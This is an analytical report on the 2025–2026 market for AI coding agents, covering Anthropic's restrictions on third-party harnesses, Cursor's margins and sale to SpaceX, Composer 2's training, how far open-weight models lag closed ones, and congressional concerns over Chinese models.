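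OpenClaw still works with Claude, but its users now need an API key or "extra usage", which Anthropic bills on top of the subscription. Anthropic gave the affected subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* reports that the documentation for Anthropic's agent-building kit also bars outside developers from offering a Claude login or subscription limits in their own products without Anthropic's approval. A startup therefore can't legitimately build a business on its users' subscriptions unless Anthropic agrees.

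Anthropic said it made the rule because demand from such tools was unsustainable. The Decoder thought that flat rates were incompatible with agents that run continuously at current prices. Anthropic's reason is plausible because OpenClaw can work all day without its owner, and an agent that uses the cache badly can cost three times as much to serve, as the $240 and $78 bills show. But Anthropic could have limited heavy use by setting the same token limit for every harness. Instead, it let subscribers keep using Claude Code at the flat price, so the rule eased the shortage but also favoured Anthropic's own agent.

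OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. The Next Web put the increase in some users' costs at up to 50 times. For somebody on the $20 plan, that would mean $1,000 a month, about 13 times the monthly cost with caching in the example above. Very few people can have used that much, but it gives an idea of how large the discount had been for the heaviest users. fusion94 saw a consistent pattern of Anthropic withdrawing subscription prices from everything except its own products.

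OpenAI let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode. It had more to gain than Anthropic from users who came through an outside agent, because its own coding agent had much less revenue than Claude Code at the time. A lab that opens its flat-price subscriptions to outside agents for this reason could stop when it no longer needs the extra users.

### Cursor's price rise and its margins

Token costs became a problem for Cursor in mid-2025. Its $20 Pro plan had included 500 fast requests a month, regardless of their cost. On 16 June, Cursor replaced them with $20 of model use at API prices. At Opus 5.5's prices, that would cover about a quarter of the cached month in the example. vc.ru links to a report about developers who abandoned the editor after the company "quietly" introduced the limits, including one who had used up a month's subscription in three days. Cursor apologized on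 4 July and promised refunds for unexpected charges, but some users still left for competitors.

Claude Code's prices moved in the other direction. Its first users had paid by the token, but Anthropic added it to the Max subscriptions in May 2025 and to the $20 Pro plan in June, the same month Cursor introduced its limits. Claude Code's run-rate revenue rose about fivefold between July and October. The timing suggests that price mattered, although Claude's models also improved during those months, and Cursor still doubled its revenue between June and November.

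Asplund, an outsider, estimates Cursor's gross margin at about −20 percent, which means Cursor spent about $1.20 on delivering the service for every dollar that customers paid. At a run-rate of $4 billion, that would be a loss of $800 million a year before most salaries. Windsurf seems to have had the same problem. TechCrunch reported in August 2025, citing an unnamed source, that Windsurf's gross margin had been strongly negative.

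If Cursor had spent the whole $1.20 on Claude at list price, Anthropic would have kept roughly a dollar of it after serving costs. But Cursor also bought from OpenAI and Google, ran its own models, and presumably got discounts. Still, a good part of Cursor's loss must have been profit for its competitors. Tunguz (2026), an investor, likewise writes that Cursor's reliance on its competitors' models "pressures margins".

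Young companies often sell below cost to grow, and Cursor's investors were happy to fund this, so a negative margin doesn't prove that a supplier is squeezing a startup. Anthropic had only 12 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying serving costs in the first half of 2025, when Claude Code was new, so the large gap between its margin and Cursor's is recent.

The squeeze also affects some customers much more than others. Cursor told Forbes that businesses accounted for 75 percent of its revenue by May 2026, and a business that pays Anthropic by the token for Claude Code doesn't get the flat price. Cursor began as a tool for individual developers, and it may have turned to businesses partly to move away from the customers on whom it was losing the most money. But companies that sell software to developers often make that move anyway, because businesses have more money.

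### Rival explanations

A better model is the most obvious explanation for Claude Code's rise. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Cursor went into what Forbes calls a kind of "war mode" to defend its position. Asplund argues that Claude Code and Opus 4.5 together moved programmers from getting help inside an editor to handing over whole tasks.

But Cursor's customers could use Opus 4.5 too. Between the end of December and February, Cursor's run-rate rose by about two-thirds, from $1.2 billion to $2 billion, while Claude Code's more than doubled. The new model probably helped both products, so it can't by itself explain why Claude Code grew faster. The difference could have come from the flat price, from software better suited to long tasks, or from customers who preferred to buy from the company that made the model.

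Anthropic's overall results suggest that customers follow the best model. Its revenue grew by 147 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but by only 45 percent in the third, to $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Zvi attributes the slowdown to a period when Claude was weaker relative to its rivals, and also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products was nearing saturation. If Zvi is right, owning a model gives a lab an advantage only while that model is among the best.

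xAI's experience points the same way. Its models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. By April 2026 the figure was 0.6 trillion, as Tunguz reports. xAI had its own models and one of the largest data centres in the world, and it lost 90 percent of this traffic in about half a year.

The quality of the labs' software explains less of their lead than one might expect. When researchers ran the same Claude model in Claude Code and in outside harnesses, they found little or no difference in the share of tasks it solved. This is also evidence against joint training of model and harness as the main cause. Such tests don't measure how pleasant an agent is to use or how well it fits into a team's work. The idea of handing whole tasks to an agent wasn't new either. Cognition's Devin had offered that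 in 2024, yet Cognition's revenue run-rate in April 2026, even with Windsurf included, was about a fifth of Claude Code's in February.

Capital gave Anthropic a huge advantage over any startup. According to Zvi, it had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could therefore sell Claude Code below its market value for years. But investors gave Anthropic the money largely because of its models, so capital isn't entirely separate from model ownership as an explanation.

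GitHub Copilot helps test whether capital or distribution explains why the labs' agents overtook the startups'. Its owner, Microsoft, had more money than any AI lab, and a large share of the world's programmers already kept their code on GitHub. In November 2024 Copilot earned about six times as much as Cursor. Seven months later Cursor's run-rate was higher than Copilot's November figure, and Asplund credits Cursor with leading the market. Neither company had trained the main model in its product, since Copilot relied mainly on OpenAI's models and Cursor rented its models too. Good software and quick decisions were enough for a startup with few resources to catch up with one of the richest companies in the world, but not to stay ahead of Anthropic, which had a leading model of its own and charged a flat price.

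Owning the model therefore looks like an important reason Claude Code overtook the startups' agents, probably more because of price than ability. The public evidence doesn't show how many people left Cursor for Claude Code, which plans they had, or why they moved, so the two effects can't be separated precisely.

### Why Cursor sold itself to SpaceX

When SpaceX announced its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in April 2026, the startup was raising $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Cursor could therefore have stayed independent and well funded.

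Cursor's explanation was that it lacked computing power. In April it wrote that it was "bottlenecked by compute" in training its own models, according to Artvoice. Tido Carriero, its vice-president of engineering, told Forbes that the shortage had lasted a long time and that he was very excited to leave it behind. SpaceX could offer Colossus, the group of data centres built by xAI, where Asplund counts more than 700,000 chips coming into use. Two billion dollars would have bought far less computing power in a market where the largest customers had already reserved much of the supply.

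Cursor wanted those chips so that it could depend less on its competitors. Asplund writes that Claude Code's success forced Cursor to declare a state of emergency and prioritize training a model. The Decoder thought competition from Cursor's suppliers had probably made a rich owner more attractive. Manus, a much smaller company, had also agreed to sell itself to a company that trained models.

Although SpaceX had its own models, chips and money, it chose to pay $60 billion for Cursor's users and data rather than try to win them with Grok. Tunguz called the April deal an option on "the distribution it couldn't retain". Cursor had more than a million daily users and over 3,000 customers who each paid at least $100,000 a year, a figure The Decoder attributes to Bloomberg. It also had records of how developers edit and accept code, which xAI could use to train a better coding model.

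The $60 billion is an uncertain measure of Cursor's value. In April, PitchBook calculated that it was 30 times Cursor's run-rate, using the February figure of $2 billion. By June the run-rate had reached $4 billion, which cut the multiple to 15. SpaceX also paid in its own shares, which PitchBook considered expensive. PitchBook valued SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses at about $1.5 trillion, against a rumoured $2 trillion for the whole company, and attributed the rest to a story about AI. If PitchBook was right, Cursor's owners received shares worth closer to $45 billion, less than the valuation they could have had by staying independent.

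The shareholders also had ordinary reasons to accept, since the offer was up to a fifth higher than the valuation in the funding round and they could eventually sell SpaceX shares on the stock market. Cursor had little to lose by agreeing to the option. If the purchase fell through, SpaceX would owe it $1.5 billion in cash and an $8.5 billion deferred fee for services, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026). The sale shows that the people who knew Cursor's finances best thought $2 billion and a fast-growing business might not be enough to compete with its own suppliers, but it doesn't prove that Cursor would have failed on rented models.

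SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists the Cursor purchase among the causes. Cursor's contribution must have been small, because SpaceX owned it for only the last 48 days of the quarter, when it would have brought in about $500 million at its June run-rate. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that most of the revenue came from renting out computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic alone agreed to pay $3.75 billion a quarter, so SpaceX was earning far more from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, than from Cursor.

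## Can a startup move to another supplier or to its own model?

A startup that loses one lab's model can usually rent a comparable one from another lab. If every closed supplier refused it, it could run an open-weight model, which by most measurements from 2026 would put it four to seven months behind closed models. Cursor trained its own coding model, Composer 2, which came close to the best closed models on Cursor's own tests. But Cursor built Composer 2 on a Chinese model, and in November 2026 a congressional report revealed that the company planned to explore giving up Chinese models.

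### Another lab's model

Renting a model from a second lab is the quickest way to leave the current supplier, because the startup still doesn't have to run a model itself. In the earlier example, which used assumed times for each step, the switch took seven weeks.

How long a switch takes depends on how much other software relies on the old model. The food delivery company DoorDash told a congressional inquiry that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash was talking about open-weight models, and it had a reason to play down its dependence on them to worried lawmakers. Still, the range is believable. A model that summarizes support calls is easy to swap, but an agent's tools, tests and checks are built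 around the behavior of the model it runs on.

Suppose five engineers who cost $25,000 a month each spend six months on the change:

5 × 6 × $25,000 = $750,000

That bill would have been small for Cursor. A startup with ten engineers would have to put five of them on the work for six months, which would probably hurt it more than the expense.

A startup that switches models usually moves to one that is only slightly less capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has lately risen by about 15 points a year, so a gap in points can be expressed as months of progress. The table compares GPT-5.5 with three alternatives available in late May 2026.

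| Model | Index score | Points below GPT-5.5 | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 158.2 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 156.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | 151.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

A startup that lost access to OpenAI's models that month and switched to Google's or Anthropic's would have lost less than two months of progress. It might have lost none, because the uncertainty in each score is larger than the gaps between the three closed models.

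An overall index can hide differences that matter to one startup's customers. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers and had OpenAI's startup fund as an early investor, added models from Anthropic and Google in May 2025. In Harvey's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at drafting legal documents but weaker than OpenAI's o3 at preparing oral arguments, because it didn't fully account for rules of evidence such as hearsay. If Harvey had been forced to replace o3 with Gemini for everything, its product would have become noticeably worse for trial lawyers, though it might have improved for contract lawyers.

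### An open-weight model

Moving to an open-weight model takes more work because the startup also has to arrange hosting. It first checks that the licence allows its kind of business. Then it either downloads the parameters and runs the model on rented machines, or pays a hosting company that already offers it. Finally, it adapts its harness and tests the result, as it would for a closed model.

A startup that runs a large model on its own hardware needs many chips. Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 520 gigabytes, so the startup needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Most startups will prefer to use a hosting company. Several hosts can offer the same open model, so no single supplier can cut the startup off from it.

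Open models are usually much cheaper to use. According to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones. But a cheap model that needs more attempts may not save much, so cost per finished task is a better comparison. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices, so a startup may pay its host a different amount.

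Airbnb isn't a startup, but its use of open-weight models is well documented. It runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models through American hosting companies. Bot Mutiny reports that one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. According to Uren, Airbnb told the inquiry that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". Uren also cites OpenRouter data showing that 60 percent of the tokens requested from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's users aren't typical, since large companies often buy directly from a lab, but its data also leave out everyone who runs an open model privately.

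An agent can lose a lot of ability if a startup simply swaps in an open model. Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 in its own harness before any further training, and the model solved 36.0 percent of Cursor's internal test tasks, compared with 63.9 percent for GPT-5.4. Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software problems in several programming languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than its developer, Moonshot, had reported. GLM-5 scored 6.4 points below its developer's figure, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 2.0 points. This fits the earlier evidence that some open models depend heavily on the harness they were trained with, although GLM-5 did better on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness than in its developer's.

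### How far behind are open models?

Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open model with the highest index score and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the number of days since that date.

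Epoch's rule for deciding whether a closed model is "significantly better" favours open models. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it beat that model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

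Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind closed models on the day it came out. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Closed models had passed that score by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading labs don't release everything they have.

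AISI compared models by release date, but only for cybersecurity. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the attack simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But the longer lag may be more relevant to agent startups, because they sell products that carry out long sequences of steps.

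The gap of four to seven months that AISI measured was down from six to ten months for open models released in 2025. Later results don't show it closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists studies that put open models about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

A model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that this matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60. A startup's users compare its agent with what they can get elsewhere today, so they would have seen the nine-point gap.

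### How Cursor built Composer 2

A startup can narrow the gap by training an open model for its own product. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor did this. The team started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 because the model did well on internal tests of coding knowledge and was practical to run. Moonshot had already paid for the general training, which Epoch estimates took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

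Cursor then continued the pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, on a large collection of mostly code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the maximum length to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long sessions, and a final phase used examples of specific coding tasks.

Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning, scoring several attempts at each coding problem for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. The model worked in a copy of Cursor's product with the same tools. It also learned to summarize its progress when a session grew long. Training discouraged summaries that lost important information, because they tended to lead to failed attempts.

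Cursor could also train the model to save money. It subtracted a penalty for effort from the score:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. For example, with k = 1 and q = 2, the formula becomes x / (1 + x). Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 0.009. The model learns to finish easy jobs quickly but can keep working on hard ones, which is valuable to a company that pays for every token its users consume.

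Training had side effects that Cursor had to correct with additional rewards and penalties. At one point the model began leaving long reasoning passages in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. CursorBench is Cursor's internal benchmark. Brackets show the developers' own scores where the technical report lists them. Cursor ran the other tests in its own harness, except for Claude's first Terminal-Bench scores, which come from Claude Code.

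| Model | Release | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48.4 | 73.8 (76.2) | 52.1 (59.8) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

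Training Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 added 25 points on CursorBench, taking it from well behind Claude Opus 4.5 to within three points of GPT-5.4. Composer 2 would have led every closed model Cursor tested until GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, so it lagged by weeks on that benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached Composer 2's level about four months earlier, and Composer 2 scored less than one point above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5.

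The gain was largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' tasks and ran in the harness it had used to train Composer 2. The training may have worked as intended, since CursorBench tasks resemble customers' work more than public benchmarks do. Their instructions are much vaguer, and the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. But Composer 2 may also have learned the habits of one company's programmers, and nobody outside Cursor can run the benchmark to check.

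Composer 2 was also cheap to run. It solved about as many CursorBench tasks as large closed models did at high effort, at a cost per task similar to that of smaller closed models or large ones at low effort. Given how much Cursor was losing on tokens it bought from competitors, the low cost may have mattered as much as the scores.

It is hard to tell how much work Cursor's users give to Composer. In November 2025 Cursor claimed that its own models generated more code than almost any others in the world, but that total probably included tab completion, which produces a lot of code in small pieces. Composer could have handled most of the traffic that didn't go to Claude or OpenAI's models, or Gemini and Grok could have handled much of it.

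Few startups could copy the whole project. Cursor's reinforcement learning ran across GPU clusters in three regions, and its system for practice sessions can manage hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers in each of several clusters. Cursor also had to keep training, because Composer 1, which scored 38.0 on CursorBench, and Composer 1.5, which scored 44.2, would both have looked weak beside the closed models of March 2026. The company was still so short of computing power that it sold itself to SpaceX. The labs' terms also barred it from training on their models' outputs as a shortcut.

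### Cognition and Harvey

Cognition used a similar method to build a faster model. Windsurf had released its own SWE-1 models in May 2025, shortly before it lost access to Claude. After buying Windsurf, Cognition trained an open-weight model with reinforcement learning inside Windsurf's harness and released it in October as SWE-1.5. It didn't name the base model, which outsiders suspected was Chinese. By Cognition's figures, SWE-1.5 solved about 40 percent of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 44 percent. But SWE-1.5 ran up to 13 times as fast on specialized chips. Cognition continued to offer Claude to users who cared more about ability than speed.

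Training a custom model doesn't always make a startup less dependent on its supplier. For its first custom model, Harvey worked with OpenAI to train on American case law, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal text. Lawyers at large firms preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time. But the model was a version of OpenAI's, so Harvey couldn't take it to another supplier.

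The advantage didn't last either. When Harvey added Anthropic and Google models in May 2025, it said that several general models, including some from OpenAI's rivals, now outperformed its original system on its own legal benchmark. Ji Yichao of Manus had similarly seen GPT-3 make his earlier startup's models irrelevant. A startup that trains on an open base model can repeat its training whenever a better one comes out, but only if it has the money and better open models keep being released.

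### If every closed supplier refused

The lag gives a rough upper limit on what a startup would lose if no lab would sell to it. METR measures an agent by the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. On recent estimates, that length doubles about every four months. If a startup's model is L months behind and task length doubles every D months, then:

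share of task length kept = 2^(−L / D)

If the replacement model is four months behind and the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, the startup's agent would handle tasks half as long. An agent that could do eight-hour tasks would drop to four-hour tasks. On Epoch's index, a four-month lag is 5 points at a rate of 15 points a year.

| Lag | Task length kept | Index points lost |
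|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch's main estimate) | 50% | 5 |
| 6 months (Epoch's stricter rule) | 35% | 7.5 |
| 7 months (upper end of AISI's range) | 30% | 9 |
| 16 months (a 4-month lag plus a year without new open models) | 6% | 20 |

The 5 points in the top row understate the gap. When Epoch compared the best open and closed scores directly, the average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. The two figures differ because the four-month estimate treats an open model as having caught up when it is probably still slightly worse. At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap is equivalent to a lag of a little over six months, close to the result of the stricter rule. A startup can therefore expect to lose about two-thirds of the task length rather than half.

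That would put the startup at a serious disadvantage against the labs' own agents, but its agent would still improve. With a four-month lag, the agent that dropped from eight-hour tasks to four-hour tasks would be back at eight hours four months later, when the labs' agents could do sixteen-hour tasks. Losing access to only one lab's models would matter much less. By the same formula, moving from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 in May would have shortened the tasks the agent could do by about a quarter, if the two-point gap on the index was real.

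A startup that trains its open model further could lose less than this on its main job, as Cursor did on its own tests, but it could lose more in several situations.

The labs might keep their best models for themselves, as Anthropic did for a time with its Mythos-class models. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones include only closed models that outsiders can test. If a lab sold a new model only inside its own agent, startups would be further behind that agent than the estimates suggest. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

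Open models may also depend on closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of the Chinese labs' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, and the American labs stopped selling access altogether, open models would improve more slowly and fall further behind the closed ones. This wouldn't happen if the labs refused only agent startups.

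China could also stop the supply of new open models. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, says Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that officials in Beijing were discussing export restrictions on advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect that developers could release basic models freely, while the strongest would need a security review and the most sensitive would stay in China. A commentator for Tech Policy Press doubts that Beijing would clamp down for fear of people in China using open models to organize against the government, because the authorities already control the internet there closely. Beijing could still have other motives, such as keeping cyber capabilities from rivals.

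If new releases stopped, startups could keep the models they had already downloaded, but they would fall a month further behind the frontier each month. After a year, a four-month lag would become sixteen months, and an agent on the old model could handle tasks only about a sixteenth as long as those a frontier agent could. American companies could fill part of the gap, but Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open model came tenth in a ranking cited by the House committees, behind six Chinese ones.

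Open models can also lag further behind in the one skill a startup needs than they do on average. They were further behind in AISI's long attack simulation than in its short tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A security startup would have a harder time without closed models than a startup that summarizes meetings would.

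### Washington's objections to Chinese models

The two House committees opened their investigation into Airbnb and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on 29 April 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They later added DoorDash. Their report came out on 20 November under the names of the two Republican chairmen. It compares Chinese AI models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove.

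Anysphere told the committees that it planned to "explore phasing out PRC-developed open-weight models because of geopolitical risk", according to the report quoted in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. Cursor gave no public timeline and named no replacement for Kimi, according to Under30CEO, a business site for founders.

To replace Moonshot's Kimi, Cursor would have to repeat much of Composer 2's training, because that training changed Kimi's own parameters. Cursor could reuse its practice problems, testing system and method. Grok, which Cursor has helped SpaceX train, is an obvious replacement. An independent startup replacing Kimi would have to start from a weaker American open model or go back to renting models from the labs.

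Of the committees' 12 recommendations, those on government work could affect startups most. The committees want Congress and the administration to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. They would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on such models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order already bars civilian agencies from using DeepSeek. If the broader rule covered tools that contractors use, a defence contractor might have to stop its programmers from using a coding agent built on Kimi, and the startup that sells it would lose customers.

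A general ban on private use looks less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that anyone can download open models and that a ban could conflict with constitutional free speech protections. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says the administration may also hesitate to harm American startups that rely on these models. It has considered the milder step of requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Disclosure could still hurt a startup. Cursor's use of Kimi became public only after an outside developer identified the model, which suggests that the company didn't expect customers to like it.

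The security case against the models is mixed. Bot Mutiny cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which would be a problem for a coding agent. But Uren calls the report's discussion of security risks "a bit handwavy" because it warns of dangers that ordinary tests might not detect, which could be true of any model. Companies can also take precautions. DoorDash said it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the downloaded files for tampering.

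One recommendation would help startups switch away from the frontier labs' models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees want a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Developers could then learn from the labs' models in ways that the labs' terms now forbid. The labs would have to agree to help build these alternatives to their own models, or Congress would have to make them.

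## What restrains a lab from cutting off or squeezing the startups it supplies?

The prospect of losing sales restrains a lab more than the law does. A lab that cuts off a startup loses the startup's payments, and it recovers them only if enough of the startup's users switch to the lab's own agent instead of staying with the startup on a rival's model. Competition law mainly binds dominant companies, and it is hard to show that any lab is dominant while several sell comparable models. The prospect of losing sales restrains a lab less when computing capacity is scarce, because other customers will buy the capacity the startup would have used.

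### How much Anthropic depends on its customers

Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece, according to the draft prospectus seen by Reuters. The Information had earlier reported that some investors guessed Anthropic's two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). Both products gave many programmers access to Claude, but Cursor's run-rates suggest that its own revenue in 2025 was only around $550 million. To be one of the two, Cursor would have had to spend roughly all of that revenue on Claude. A company that sells below cost can do that, but Cursor would have had little left to pay other suppliers.

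By 2026 no single customer was as important. None provided more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months, and the five largest together provided about 25 percent, according to the public prospectus, quoted in Financial Express. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for those months at $33.2 billion, so the five paid about $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average. Their share may still be falling. Customers outside the top five generated 79 percent of third-quarter revenue, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026), which leaves 21 percent for the top five.

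An average top-five customer therefore brings in about 5 percent of revenue. Anthropic's fast growth weakens the leverage this gives the customer. Its revenue grew by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters, and at that pace it would replace the customer's revenue in about 12 days. Anthropic tells investors it expects growth to slow, which would make each large customer harder to replace.

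Anthropic has also committed to buying huge amounts of computing power, whether or not customers want it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) notes that many customers, by contrast, can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Observer reports that purchase commitments and leases worth $70.7 billion fall due in the year to September 2027. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September 2026, according to Sacra. Even if all of that arrived within the year, it would cover about a fifth of what Anthropic owes. Anthropic has been offering companies cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year deals with minimum spending, and it would lose that guaranteed income if it dropped a customer who had signed one.

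Enforcing the rules is expensive too. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Removing all of them would cost at least as much as losing an average top-five customer. This may be one reason enforcement has been patchy.

The cloud companies have more leverage over Anthropic than any startup does, because nearly half of its sales go through them. Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" (quoted in Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). It warns that they could favour their own models and can see its prices and commercial terms. If Anthropic refused to supply GitHub Copilot, it would risk losing Copilot's payments and starting a dispute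 with Microsoft, which owns Copilot, resells Anthropic's models and supplies it with computing power.

An independent startup doesn't have that protection, and buying Claude through a cloud account may not give it much. According to Reuters, Anthropic contracts directly with these customers even though the cloud company bills them. So Anthropic may be able to refuse a startup that buys this way too, unless the contract prevents it.

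### Would a monopolist bother?

Foreclosure occurs when a supplier cuts off or worsens supply to a customer it also competes with. Chicago school economists argued that even a monopolist usually gains nothing from this, because a chain of production contains only one monopoly profit and the monopolist can already collect all of it through the price of what it supplies.

Suppose only one lab has a model good enough for coding agents. Users will pay up to $30 a month for an agent. Each month, running the model costs the lab $4 per user, and the harness and customer support cost another $6, whether the lab or a startup provides them. Many similar startups compete, so none can charge more than its costs. The lab can therefore raise its token price to $24 per user before agents cost more than users will pay.

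| Per user, per month | Lab supplies startups | Lab refuses them and sells its own agent |
|---|---|---|
| User pays | $30 | $30 |
| Startup's own costs | $6 | None |
| Lab receives | $24 | $30 |
| Lab's costs | $4 | $10 |
| Lab's profit | $20 | $20 |

The lab earns $20 either way. If one startup has a better harness that users would pay $33 for, the lab could charge that startup up to $27 for tokens and earn $23, so cutting it off would lose the lab money.

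This argument depends on assumptions that don't fit the market for models very well. It assumes that the lab can charge the full monopoly price, but rivals prevent that. It assumes that the startup needs the same number of tokens at any price, but a startup can use fewer or send easy requests to a cheaper model. It also assumes that the startup poses no threat to the lab's main business. Cursor trained its own models, so the labs that supplied it were helping a future competitor gain users and data. A lab might accept a loss on its agent business to prevent that.

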